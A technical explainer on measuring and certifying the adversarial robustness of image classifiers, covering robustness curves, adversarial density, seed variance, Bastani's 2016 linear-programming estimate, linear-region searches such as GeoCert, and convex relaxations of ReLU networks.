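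Adversarial frequency and adversarial error differ for a classifier that gains stability by ignoring information. Göpfert and colleagues plotted an example in which one feature is always 1 or −1 and matches the correct label with probability p. A classifier that uses only that feature has an adversarial frequency of zero and an adversarial error of 1 − p for every ε below 1.

Under the true-label definition, mistakes can't improve such a classifier's score, but the score combines two different faults. A network with an adversarial error of 20% may misclassify 20% of its inputs and have no fragile ones, or it may be perfectly accurate but fragile on a fifth of its inputs. Reporting frequency alongside accuracy, as Bastani's group did, separates the two faults.

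Unlike a true-label measure, the own-label definition can be used without knowing the correct answer, so Liu's group used it to screen inputs while a network is running. On a convolutional MNIST network, rejecting every image with a proven distance below 0.01 would have filtered out 75% of the misclassified images and 3% of the correctly classified ones.

### One budget or the whole curve

The choice of ε matters more than the choice of label. Consider two made-up networks, tested on ten inputs each:

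- Network A has ρ = 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14.
- Network B has ρ = 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40.

| ε | Frequency for A | Frequency for B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 40% |
| 8 | 0% | 50% |
| 11 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 100% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 80% |

A researcher who tests at ε = 8 will correctly report that A is perfectly robust and B is not, while one who tests at ε = 15 will correctly report that A fails on every input and B on half of them.

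Averaging ρ over all inputs, as Szegedy's average distortion did, avoids the choice of ε. But the mean is 11.5 for A and 17 for B, so B scores higher even though it changes its label within 6 steps on half its inputs. A few very robust inputs can raise the mean enough to hide many fragile ones. Beyond some distance, extra robustness also has no value, because anyone looking would notice the change. That is why Bastani's group cut severity off at ε.

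Göpfert and colleagues proposed plotting the loss against ε instead of picking one value of ε. They call the true-label version a robustness curve and the own-label version, which plots frequency against ε, a margin curve. (*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, by Levene and Harris in 2026, uses "robustness curve" for a network's mean squared error as random noise grows.) Bastani's 2016 paper had already plotted how many test images had an estimated ρ below each ε, and two of its curves crossed. Measured with Szegedy's older optimiser, the network fine-tuned on that optimiser's examples had fewer such images at ε = 20 than the network fine-tuned on examples found by linear programming (0.99% against 1.12%), but more at smaller values of ε.

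Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that such reversals can occur between any two sets of budgets with no value in common. For any two such sets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower error at every budget in the second. They then looked for reversals among published CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The table gives the networks' adversarial error under PGD.

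| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training (MMR + AT) | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms (MMR-UNIV) | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training gives the best network at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust ones at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use. Attacks give only a lower bound on the true error, so the one-point gap between 91% and 92% means little. The reversal between adversarial training and the robust loss is much larger, since adversarial training's error is 5 points lower at the smallest budget and 19 points higher at the largest.

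Risse and colleagues also surveyed how researchers chose budgets. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve reported results for a single ε and five for a handful of values. Only five covered the range of values thoroughly, three of them because they studied a defence that produces a distance for every input anyway.

A fixed ε also allows a version of the circular test that Bastani's group criticised, in which a network is trained and tested with the same ε instead of the same attack. Training can push the nearest adversarial examples just past that ε, which lowers the error at ε but does little else. Risse's group saw a possible sign of this in networks trained with margin regularisation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose curves bent at about the ε used in training. Readers can see such overfitting in a curve, although reporting a curve doesn't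 prevent it.

For most purposes the curve seems the best thing to report, because the other summaries can be computed from it. Its height at ε is the frequency, and the area under it from 0 to ε is the average shortfall φ · (ε − μ). A method that estimates ρ for each input, as Bastani's does, gives the whole curve without extra computation, whereas a test at a fixed budget gives a single point. If two networks' curves cross, ranking the networks requires deciding which budgets matter. Risse and colleagues accept this and add that the answer depends on the data. The norm also has to be chosen, and changing it can alter the shape of the curve.

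The own-label curve is the cumulative distribution of ρ, so a histogram of ρ contains the same information. If the histogram had a standard shape, a couple of numbers would be enough to reproduce the curve. Liu and colleagues reported that on most of their networks the distances of correctly classified inputs followed a normal distribution, which is determined by its mean and standard deviation. But their networks were small, and a normal distribution always assigns some probability to negative distances, which are impossible. The fit is likely to be worst for the most fragile inputs, which matter most.

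Neither the curve nor the histogram shows which inputs are fragile. The curve would look the same whether the 715 fragile images of Bastani's original network were spread evenly over the digits or made up most of the roughly 1,000 MNIST test images of a single digit.

In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) argues more generally that distances, robust accuracies and certificates each describe only part of a richer structure. He replaces the norm with any suitable cost of changing an input and tracks how the share of vulnerable inputs grows as the permitted cost increases, which generalises the frequency curve. He also distinguishes whether a nearby failure exists from whether an attack can reach it. The theory provides a framework for describing robustness but not a method for computing it.

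### How much of the neighbourhood is adversarial

All the measures so far depend on the nearest adversarial example. An input with a single adversarial example at distance 5 has the same ρ as an input for which most changes of size 5 cause an error. On the small network from the first section, only about 2% of the inputs within ε = 2.6 of x = 0 are adversarial.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call this share the adversarial density. They define adversarial hardness as the largest ε at which the density stays below a chosen threshold. For the small network and a threshold of 5%, the hardness is about 2.78, slightly more than its ρ of 2.5.

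Density is the right quantity for some systems. Randomised smoothing, a widely used defence, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. A few adversarial examples close to the image don't change the result, but a large adversarial region farther out can. Baluta's group illustrated this with a drawing of two classifiers. The one with the larger minimum distance had the higher density, and smoothing made it misclassify the input while the other classifier got it right.

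Sampling can estimate density on networks far too large for exact methods, and it needs no access to the weights. But deciding whether the density for one image is below 10%, with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and a 1% chance of error, takes more than 55 million samples if the standard bounds are applied directly. Baluta and colleagues designed a series of statistical tests that usually needs far fewer.

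They also found that hardness correlates strongly with the distances at which strong attacks succeed, and suggested using it as a stand-in when comparing networks. I would be cautious about that, because hardness and ρ can rank classifiers differently. If a margin is a weighted sum of 784 pixels with weights of equal size, and its ρ is 1 brightness step, uniform noise has to reach about 21 steps before 1% of the noisy images are adversarial, because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out. If a margin depends on only one pixel and has a ρ of 10 steps, noise reaches the 1% level at 10.2 steps. The one-pixel classifier is therefore ten times as robust by ρ but about half as robust by hardness. The correlation may well hold among networks that spread their weights across pixels in similar ways, but it could fail for a defence that changes how the weights are spread.

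The case for density is strongest when there is no attacker. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the region free of adversarial examples is usually too small to be informative about ordinary disturbances. They cite a well-trained ImageNet network for which more than 90% of the regions of radius 2/255 contained an adversarial example, and point out that a raindrop on the lens changes an image by more than 2/255. They also object that ρ depends heavily on where the test input lies. An input near the edge of a large safe region gets a small ρ, even though nearly everything on one side of it is safe.

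The alternative from Huang and colleagues counts a neighbourhood as robust if the share of adversarial examples in it stays below a limit set by the user. It can also accept several labels, so that a driving system isn't penalised for mistaking a car for a truck. Deciding exactly whether a neighbourhood meets the limit is PP-complete, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP. They therefore use sampling too, and bound the probability of a wrong answer.

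Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, drop the fixed test inputs. They draw pairs of inputs from the distribution the network will encounter in use, keep the pairs that lie within a distance δ of each other, and ask how often the two outputs differ by more than k times the distance between the inputs. A network is probabilistically robust if the probability of this is at most a chosen limit. The definition covers the whole input space but gives little weight to unlikely inputs. It also requires a model of the input distribution, and nobody has one for photographs. They suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown. They proposed an algorithm but had not yet tested it.

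Density, or a related probabilistic measure, is suited to judging whether a camera will cope with rain. For security, the distance ρ is more relevant, because an attacker can search for an adversarial point however small a share of the neighbourhood such points occupy.

### How much the result depends on the training run

All of these quantities describe a single trained network, but papers often use them to show that one training method is better than another. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights, so the same method produces different networks with different seeds.

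Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness varies with the random seed. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to recognise frost in NASA images of the surface of Mars. Within each group only the seed differed, and training stopped once a network reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. Each network's result is the share of these images with a certificate at a given ε. The table gives their MNIST results and, for Mars, the results at three of the six values of ε.

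| Images | ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Networks that were almost equally accurate differed greatly in how many images the verifier could certify. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on Mars.

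Le and Cao compared this spread with eleven papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026. The largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Suppose two methods are equally good and a researcher trains one network with each. If the standard deviation between seeds is 6 points, a normal approximation gives about a 25% chance that the two networks' results differ by at least 9.85 points. If it is 28.9 points, the chance is about 80%, so comparing one network from each method gives almost no information about which method is better.

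These figures may not be directly comparable, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, while the eleven papers studied methods designed to increase certified robustness, and the results of those methods may vary less. The certified share also depends on both the network's robustness and whether the verifier succeeds within five minutes, so part of the spread may come from the verifier. The claim that the Mars spread exceeds nearly all the published improvements is based on the largest of six standard deviations. The other five lie between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the eleven improvements are bigger than that. With only 100 images, chance differences on individual images could alone produce a spread of up to 5 points.

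On MNIST the spread is too large for that explanation, but the choice of quantity magnifies it. The mean certified share drops by about 59 points as ε goes from 0.006 to 0.008. At that slope, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.001 in ε, or a seventh of the budget. So the ten networks differ only moderately in distance, even though their scores at ε = 0.007 vary widely. Plotting certified share against ε for several seeds on one graph would show this.

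A fair comparison of methods needs several networks per method. Reducing the standard error of the difference between two averages to 2.5 points takes about 12 networks per method if the standard deviation is 6 points, and nearly 270 if it is 28.9. At five minutes an image, most researchers could not measure that many networks, which is another reason to prefer a quantity that varies less.

The other seeds don't matter to someone who has already chosen a network to deploy. An obvious way to choose one is to train ten networks with different seeds and keep the most robust. Le and Cao tested this by splitting their 100 images into two halves and comparing the networks' results on each. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6%, so the best network on one half was likely to do well on the other. On the Mars images it fell as low as 31.1%, so a network picked for its score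 on 50 images could easily be ordinary on the other 50.

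## How does the 2016 linear-programming estimate work, and what did it find?

Adversarial frequency, severity and the robustness curve are computed from the value of ρ for each input. Bastani and colleagues estimated ρ by writing the network as a set of linear constraints and then discarding every linear region except the one that contains the input, which leaves a linear program.

### The network as constraints

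The encoding has a variable for every number the network computes between the image and the scores. For a single unit, call the weighted sum z and the ReLU's output h. The weighted sum is already linear, so it becomes one equation. The ReLU becomes a choice between two cases:

(z < 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z).

Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the image, are weighted sums too. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several numbers, need an "or" of the same kind. A final group of inequalities requires the score of a target label to be at least as high as every other score.

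The constraints so far are exact. Bastani and colleagues proved that the network gives an input the target label if and only if all these constraints have a solution, except that ties satisfy them for both labels. So the distance from the original input x₀ to the nearest input with that label is the smallest ε for which a solution exists within ε of x₀. ρ is the smallest of these distances over all labels other than the one the network gives x₀.

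The "or"s make this hard to compute. Linear constraints joined by "and" always describe a convex set, but an "or" can break the set into pieces. On the small network from the first section, the label changes if x ≤ −2.5 or x ≥ 3. The points −2.5 and 3 both qualify, but 0.25, halfway between them, does not. On their conference poster, Bastani and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard because of the "or"s, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Later methods keep all the "or"s by adding whole-number variables, but they require much more computation.

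### Keeping one linear region

Bastani's group removed the "or"s by running the network on x₀, noting which case holds at each ReLU, and insisting on the same case throughout the search:

- if z ≤ 0 at x₀, require z ≤ 0 and h = 0;
- if z > 0 at x₀, require z ≥ 0 and h = z.

In a max-pooling layer, whichever number is largest at x₀ must stay the largest. The remaining constraints are joined only by "and", so they form a linear program, and the inputs it permits are those in the linear region around x₀. Bastani and colleagues called this step a convex restriction. It is the opposite of a convex relaxation, which enlarges the set of possibilities until it is convex. One of their conference reviewers mistakenly described the method as a relaxation.

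On the small network at x = 0, h1 is on and the other two units are off. The linear program is

minimise t
subject to −t ≤ x ≤ t, x + 10 ≥ 0, −x − 1 ≤ 0, −x − 2 ≤ 0, 13 − (x + 10) ≤ 0.

The last inequality, which requires the label to change, is x ≥ 3. The solution is t = 3, although ρ is 2.5. Solving the same program in each of the network's four regions shows which region contains the true answer.

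| Region | Margin in the region | Distance to the nearest label change in the region |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ −1 (contains the input) | 3 − x | 3 |
| −2 ≤ x ≤ −1 | 7 + 3x | none |
| −10 ≤ x ≤ −2 | 5 + 2x | 2.5 |
| x ≤ −10 | 15 + 3x | 10 |

Bastani and colleagues chose the input's own region because of Goodfellow's argument that networks' linear behavior causes adversarial examples. A reviewer objected that a network may behave approximately linearly over a much larger area than the one where it is exactly linear. The objection seems right, because Goodfellow's argument needs only approximate linearity, which can persist after many ReLUs switch, while the linear program has to stop at the first switch.

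### A misprint in the formula

The formula that Bastani and colleagues printed for the ReLU restriction has its two cases swapped. It requires h = z for a unit that is off at x₀ and h = 0 for a unit that is on. A reviewer suggested before publication that the conditions were switched, but the error is still in the web rendering of the preprint and apparently in the proceedings version.

The form given above follows from the definition of the ReLU and agrees with the rule the group stated in words, which is to keep whichever case x₀ satisfies. The mistake is almost certainly in the typesetting and not in the program that produced the results. Combined with the original encoding, the printed version would force z = 0 at every ReLU, so on the small network x would have to equal −10, −1 and −2 at the same time. A program with that error would have found practically no adversarial examples, but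 the group's program found hundreds.

### One target label

The definition of ρ takes a minimum over all the other labels, so each MNIST image requires nine linear programs. To save time, Bastani's group solved only one per image, using the network's second most likely label as the target.

The second most likely label is not always the closest. Suppose its score is 3 below the winning label's and catches up by 1 with each brightness step, while another label's score is 4 below and catches up by 4 per step. The linear program gives a distance of at least 3, but the other label ties with the winning label after one step.

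### Adding constraints only when a solution violates them

Even with one target the program is large, because every ReLU contributes an inequality. Most of these have no influence on the answer, so Bastani and colleagues added them only when needed:

1. Solve the program with the equations alone.
2. Check the solution against all the inequalities.
3. Add the inequalities that it violates and solve again, until it violates none.

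Leaving constraints out cannot raise the minimum, so if the solution of the smaller program satisfies every constraint, it is also a solution of the full program. In the worst case, the procedure adds every constraint, and the answer is still correct.

On the small network, the procedure starts with only the constraints that define the distance, and its first solution is x = 0. This violates the condition that the label must change. Adding that condition gives x = 3, which satisfies the inequalities for all three ReLUs, so the procedure stops without adding any of those inequalities.

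For the group's MNIST network, this reduced the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds, so 10,000 test images take about four hours instead of two weeks.

### Rounding and the confidence margin

A solution of the linear program lies on the boundary between two labels, where their scores are equal. MNIST stores brightness in whole numbers, and rounding the solution often moves it back to the original label. Bastani and colleagues therefore required the target label's score to exceed every other label's by a margin α of 3.0 when they generated examples for retraining. On the small network, the same requirement would move the solution from x = 3 to x = 6.

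The 2016 paper compared its method with L-BFGS, the general-purpose optimiser that Szegedy's group had used to search for adversarial examples. It set the margin α to only 0.15 for L-BFGS, which found far fewer adversarial examples with a larger margin. Even with this margin, 8.3% of the examples L-BFGS found on the MNIST training images stopped being adversarial after rounding.

The group introduced α for retraining and did not make clear whether the measurements also used it. If they did, that is another reason the reported distances are too large.

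### An attack, not a certificate

Restricting the search to one region and fixing the target label both exclude candidate adversarial examples, possibly including the nearest one. The estimate can therefore err only by overstating ρ and understating the frequency, a bias that Bastani and colleagues acknowledged.

Any solution to the linear program is an adversarial example, so it proves an upper bound on ρ, as a successful attack does. If the program has no solution, the region contains no input with the target label, but inputs outside the region may still have it. Like an attack, the linear program can therefore find adversarial examples but can't prove that none exist outside the region it searches. The reported 7.15% of inputs with an adversarial example within 20 steps is thus a lower bound.

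Unlike a gradient attack, the linear program is certain to find the nearest input with the target label within its region, and it needs no starting point or step size. The estimate would be exact if the region contained every input within the estimated distance of x₀ and the program had tried every label. On the small network the first condition fails, because the inputs within 3 of x = 0 run from −3 to 3 and the region excludes the third of them below −1.

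The estimate also depends on how the network computes its labels, whereas pointwise robustness depends only on the labels themselves. For example, adding a fourth unit, max(0, x − 2), to the small network with a weight of 0 in the margin changes no scores, so ρ is still 2.5. But the new unit is off at x = 0, so the linear program has to keep x ≤ 2, where the margin never falls below 1. The program then has no solution, and the input counts as robust at every ε. Similarly, a real network could appear more robust by having smaller linear regions.

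### Results on MNIST

Bastani's group measured the robustness of LeNet, a small convolutional network, after replacing its units with ReLUs. They retrained it in two ways, once with adversarial examples from L-BFGS and once with examples from the linear program. In each round, they generated examples from the original training images, added them to the training set and continued training at a lower learning rate. Both methods took about 1.5 seconds per image and used the second most likely label as the target. The table gives frequency and severity at ε = 20, measured with each method.

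| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by LP | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| L-BFGS examples, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| L-BFGS examples, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| LP examples, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| LP examples, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

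Severity is measured in brightness steps. The original table labels the unit "pixels", which seems to have led a reviewer to read the CIFAR-10 severity as the number of pixels an attacker must change.

The linear program found adversarial examples on the original network for more than five times as many test images as L-BFGS did. The signed-gradient method found only four adversarial examples, even when run on the 60,000 training images.

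Two rounds of retraining on L-BFGS examples reduced the frequency measured with L-BFGS by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%. The frequency measured with the linear program fell by less than 3%, from 7.15% to 6.97%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to the adversarial examples that L-BFGS finds.

Training on linear-programming examples lowered the frequency by both measures, and the group concluded that the resulting network had learned to handle both kinds of adversarial example. Accuracy on unchanged images rose slightly in every case.

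### How well the figures support the conclusions

These figures support the overfitting finding even if the linear program is inaccurate. The L-BFGS score improved substantially, but another search still found adversarial examples for 697 images, almost as many as before. Those examples exist regardless of how many others the linear program missed. Bastani's argument about the circular test predicted this overfitting.

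The claim that retraining on linear-programming examples works better has less support. The network's best result, the fall from 7.15% to 5.03%, was measured with the same algorithm that generated its training examples, so this is the circular test again, with the linear program as A. A reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues objected that the group still used its own algorithm to measure ρ, and asked for evidence that finding more adversarial examples makes an estimate less biased. The group's case is stronger on the second point, because both methods can only overstate ρ, so whichever finds a genuine adversarial example closer to the input has the better estimate for that input. But a method that is more accurate on the original network may lose its advantage on a network trained against it, because retraining may have moved the nearest adversarial examples into another linear region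 or toward a different label, where the linear program doesn't search.

The evidence is weak when measured with L-BFGS, the only other algorithm in the table. The fall from 1.32% to 1.12% is a difference of 20 images, with a standard error of about 16 if the two counts are independent. The L-BFGS-trained network scored better still, at 0.99%, but that is a further difference of only 13 images, with a standard error of about 14. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because the networks were tested on the same images, but the table doesn't show how many fragile images they have in common. The fall from 715 to 503 images under the linear program is more than six standard errors, which is too large to be a sampling accident.

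However, the L-BFGS curves of the two retrained networks cross, so the frequency at ε = 20 alone does not fully compare them. The average shortfall measured by L-BFGS, φ · (ε − μ), is 0.107 steps for the original network, 0.090 after retraining on L-BFGS examples and 0.087 after retraining on linear-programming examples. The two retrained networks are practically equal on this measure.

The two sets of training examples also differed in confidence margin, which was 3.0 for the linear program's examples and only 0.15 for those from L-BFGS. Bastani and colleagues remarked that a small margin gives a smaller improvement in robustness, so part of the linear program's advantage may come from its larger margin. They could have separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the margin by retraining on linear-programming examples with a margin of 0.15.

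The L-BFGS baseline is also open to some doubt. If the software that Bastani's group used minimised the L2 norm, as Szegedy's published formula does, L-BFGS was looking for the nearest point in a different norm, which would partly explain why it did poorly in the L-infinity norm. A reviewer of the group's paper complained that they hadn't checked whether they had reproduced L-BFGS correctly.

The comparison uses only one architecture and one network per condition. Le and Cao's results on random seeds are a reason to be cautious about differences between single networks, although networks retrained from a common starting point may vary less than networks trained from scratch.

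### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Bastani and colleagues measured a 23-layer network called network-in-network. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. The network was far more fragile than LeNet, with a frequency of 61.5% at ε = 20.

One round of retraining on linear-programming examples reduced the frequency only to 59.6%, though the severity improved, with the average shortfall falling from 10.6 steps to 9.6. The nearest adversarial examples moved somewhat farther away, but most stayed well within 20 steps. Accuracy on unchanged images fell from 91.31% to 90.35%, or about 11% more errors. The group wrote that a significant improvement would need new techniques.

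Bastani and colleagues didn't run L-BFGS on this network, as a reviewer pointed out. The CIFAR-10 experiment shows that the linear program can handle a larger network, but without that comparison it can't confirm the overfitting result or show that the retrained network resists any other search. The same reviewer doubted that the method could generate enough examples to retrain a network on ImageNet. Even for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, one round at this speed takes six to nine days on such a processor.

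### Searching many linear regions

Another suggestion in the reviews of Bastani and colleagues was to choose randomly between the cases of each "or" instead of always keeping the one that holds at x₀. Croce and Hein (2018) developed a similar search in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. They picked random points, found the linear region around each point and solved for the nearest adversarial example in that region.

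They used the L2 norm, which makes the problem in each region a quadratic program instead of a linear one, but the method is otherwise the same. With the L-infinity norm, each problem would be a linear program. Solving the problem in every region and keeping the smallest distance would give ρ exactly, but a large network has far too many regions to do this.

Moving from one region to its neighbour doesn't work well either. The best point in a region usually lies where many of its boundaries meet, so the number of neighbouring regions there is enormous. Croce and Hein sampled instead:

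1. Take a first adversarial example from DeepFool, a fast attack, and move it toward the original input until it reaches the boundary between labels.
2. Solve the quadratic program in the input's own region, as the 2016 method does.
3. Pick random points around several of the adversarial examples found so far, including some up to 1.5 times as far away as the best one, and solve the program in the region around each point.
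4. Pick random points around the best example alone and do the same, then return to step 3 with a smaller radius.

Keeping some of the worse examples in step 3 helps the search leave a poor neighbourhood. With the paper's settings, it examines at most 1,531 regions per image.

Croce and Hein compared the results with exact distances for the first 50 MNIST test images on two very small networks. One network had a single layer of 50 units, and the other had two layers of 50 and 15 units. The table gives each method's result as a multiple of the exact distance.

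| Method | 50 units: mean | 50 units: worst image | 50 + 15 units: mean | 50 + 15 units: worst image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over linear regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| L-BFGS | 1.27 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 1.35 |

The search found the exact distance for all 50 images on both networks. It took about 2 seconds per image on one network and under half a second on the other, while the exact method took more than 1,000 seconds. L-BFGS came close to the exact distance on one network but overstated it by 27% on average on the other, so a correction factor calculated for one network would be wrong for another. L-BFGS and Carlini and Wagner's attack overstated the distance noticeably for about 30% of the images even where they did best on average.

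Networks with 50 or 65 units are an easy test for a search that can visit 1,531 regions. On larger networks, where computing exact distances was infeasible, Croce and Hein could only compare their search with other attacks. They trained 18 networks with one, five or ten layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. On 16 of them, Carlini and Wagner's attack found distances that were on average 1.3% to 9.0% longer than those from Croce and Hein's search.

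On some images, the new search missed much closer adversarial examples. For one image, Carlini and Wagner's attack found an example only 27% as far away as the one the search had found. Croce and Hein took 79 images on which that attack had found a clearly closer example and reran their search repeatedly, starting each run from the previous result. After seven runs, the search had found a closer example than the attack on only 24 of the 79. On most of the others, a known adversarial example was still closer.

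### Scaling up the search

The 2018 method handled only fully connected networks of up to about 10,000 units. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness using established attacks*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) extended it to convolutional and residual networks, the largest with over 2.8 million units.

Most of the gain came from a new solver for the quadratic programs. It runs on a graphics processor and never writes out the full list of constraints, which would not fit in memory. It also works on the dual, a companion problem whose values never exceed the original problem's minimum. Once a dual value is larger than the best distance so far, the region can't contain anything closer, so the solver moves on. Croce and colleagues reported that the new solver was about a thousand times faster than the old one.

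They also stopped using DeepFool to find a starting point. For each of the most likely wrong labels, the search takes the nearest training image to which the network assigns that label and moves from it toward the original image until it reaches the boundary. It then examines 400 or 500 regions from each starting point, or up to 2,500 per image on MNIST, where there are five starting points.

The largest differences appeared on an MNIST network adversarially trained with L-infinity changes. Croce and colleagues attacked it in the L2 norm, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows robust accuracy on the first 500 test images.

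| Attack | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 94.8% | 93.2% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| PGD, 1 start | 92.4% | 88.6% | 81.2% | 75.8% | 65.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 steps | 88.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 53.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 87.8% | 74.8% | 53.6% | 24.8% | 6.4% |
| Search over linear regions | 73.6% | 25.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

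At ε = 2.0, a researcher using PGD with 10,000 restarts would have reported that the network withstood attack on more than half the images, when the true share was at most 3.2%. However, searching 2,500 regions at up to 500 solver steps each took up to 1.25 million steps per image, compared with up to 400,000 gradient steps for PGD.

On other networks the advantage was small or absent. For an MNIST network with ordinary training, the search and the two strongest alternatives agreed to within a few percentage points at every ε. For one with adversarial training in the L2 norm, PGD with 10,000 restarts did better, leaving 36.6% robust accuracy at ε = 2.5, compared with 41.6% for the search. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 networks, Carlini and Wagner's attack was slightly ahead. Croce and colleagues recommended their search mainly because it was never more than 5 percentage points behind the best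 known result in their experiments, while every other attack was at least 50 points behind in some case.

These results can't be used to correct the 2016 figures, because the norm and the networks are different and neither study reported how well searching only the input's own region works. Croce and Hein noted only that this region "contains in some cases already the optimal adversarial input". The true adversarial frequency on LeNet could be close to 7.15% or well above it.

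### Searching regions in order of distance

There is no way to know when a random search has finished. GeoCert, which Jordan and colleagues published in 2019, uses the same geometry but visits linear regions in order of their distance from the input, which makes it exact.

GeoCert starts in the region containing the input and lists the distance to each of that region's boundaries, including any place where the label changes. It then crosses the nearest boundary, adds the new region's boundaries to the list, and repeats. When the nearest item on the list is a label change, its distance is ρ, because the search has already covered everything closer.

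On the small network, the list begins with a region boundary at distance 1 (x = −1) and a label change at distance 3, which is the single-region estimate. Crossing the boundary at x = −1 adds another boundary at distance 2, and crossing that one adds a label change at distance 2.5. That label change is now the nearest item, so the search ends before reaching the one at distance 3, and ρ = 2.5.

The distance GeoCert has covered is a lower bound on ρ at every stage, here 1, then 2, then 2.5. It therefore still provides a certificate if it runs out of time, which neither the 2016 estimate nor a random search can do. However, GeoCert has to visit every region closer than the nearest adversarial example, and a large network can have an enormous number of such regions.

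## Can a linear program prove that no adversarial example exists?

Proving robustness can take much less computation than a search like GeoCert's if the proof rules out adversarial examples in all the nearby linear regions together instead of one by one. Such a proof uses linear constraints to describe a convex set that contains every output the network can produce for inputs within ε of the original, then checks that the label stays the same throughout that set.

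This is a convex relaxation. The set also contains combinations of values that the network never produces, so the check can fail a robust input, but it can't pass a fragile one. The 2016 estimate can instead overestimate robustness, because its convex restriction can leave out real adversarial examples.

### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

Most of these methods build on a relaxation that Ehlers (2017) used in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every input within ε of the image. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and its output h equals z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and h is 0. Both cases are linear, so only a unit that might switch, with l below 0 and u above 0, needs relaxing.

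The graph of such a unit consists of two line segments, one flat from z = l to z = 0 and one rising from there to height u at z = u. Ehlers replaced the graph with the triangle that has these segments as two of its sides:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third inequality keeps the output on or below the straight line between the two ends of the graph. Together, the three inequalities describe the smallest convex set that contains the whole graph, so they are the best possible convex relaxation of one ReLU as a function of z. All three must hold at once, which removes the "or" that made the exact problem hard.

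The area of the triangle is −l·u/2, which means that the relaxation is only as good as the limits l and u.

### Limits for every unit

The limits must hold for every allowed input, or the proof is invalid. In the first layer they are easy to calculate exactly, because a weighted sum changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

The simplest way to bound the units in later layers is interval arithmetic, which carries each unit's lowest and highest possible values forward and assumes the worst case for each unit separately. Ehlers started from these intervals and tightened them by solving two linear programs per unit, one to minimise its value and one to maximise it. Tighter limits make the triangles smaller, which allows still tighter limits, so the process can be repeated.

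The small network from the first section has only one hidden layer, so the limits on its hidden units' weighted sums are exact. At x = 0 with ε = 2.4, the weighted sum ranges from 7.6 to 12.4 for h1, from −3.4 to 1.4 for h2 and from −4.4 to 0.4 for h3. So h1 is always on, but h2 and h3 can be on or off and need triangles.

In deeper networks the errors build up. Suppose the small network had a second hidden layer with a ReLU that took the margin m as its input. The true range of m is 0.2 to 4, so this ReLU would always be on. But linear programming with the triangles gives a range of −0.13 to 4.28, and interval arithmetic gives −5 to 5.8. With either range the ReLU appears able to switch off, so it gets a triangle it doesn't need, and this loosens the limits for the next layer.

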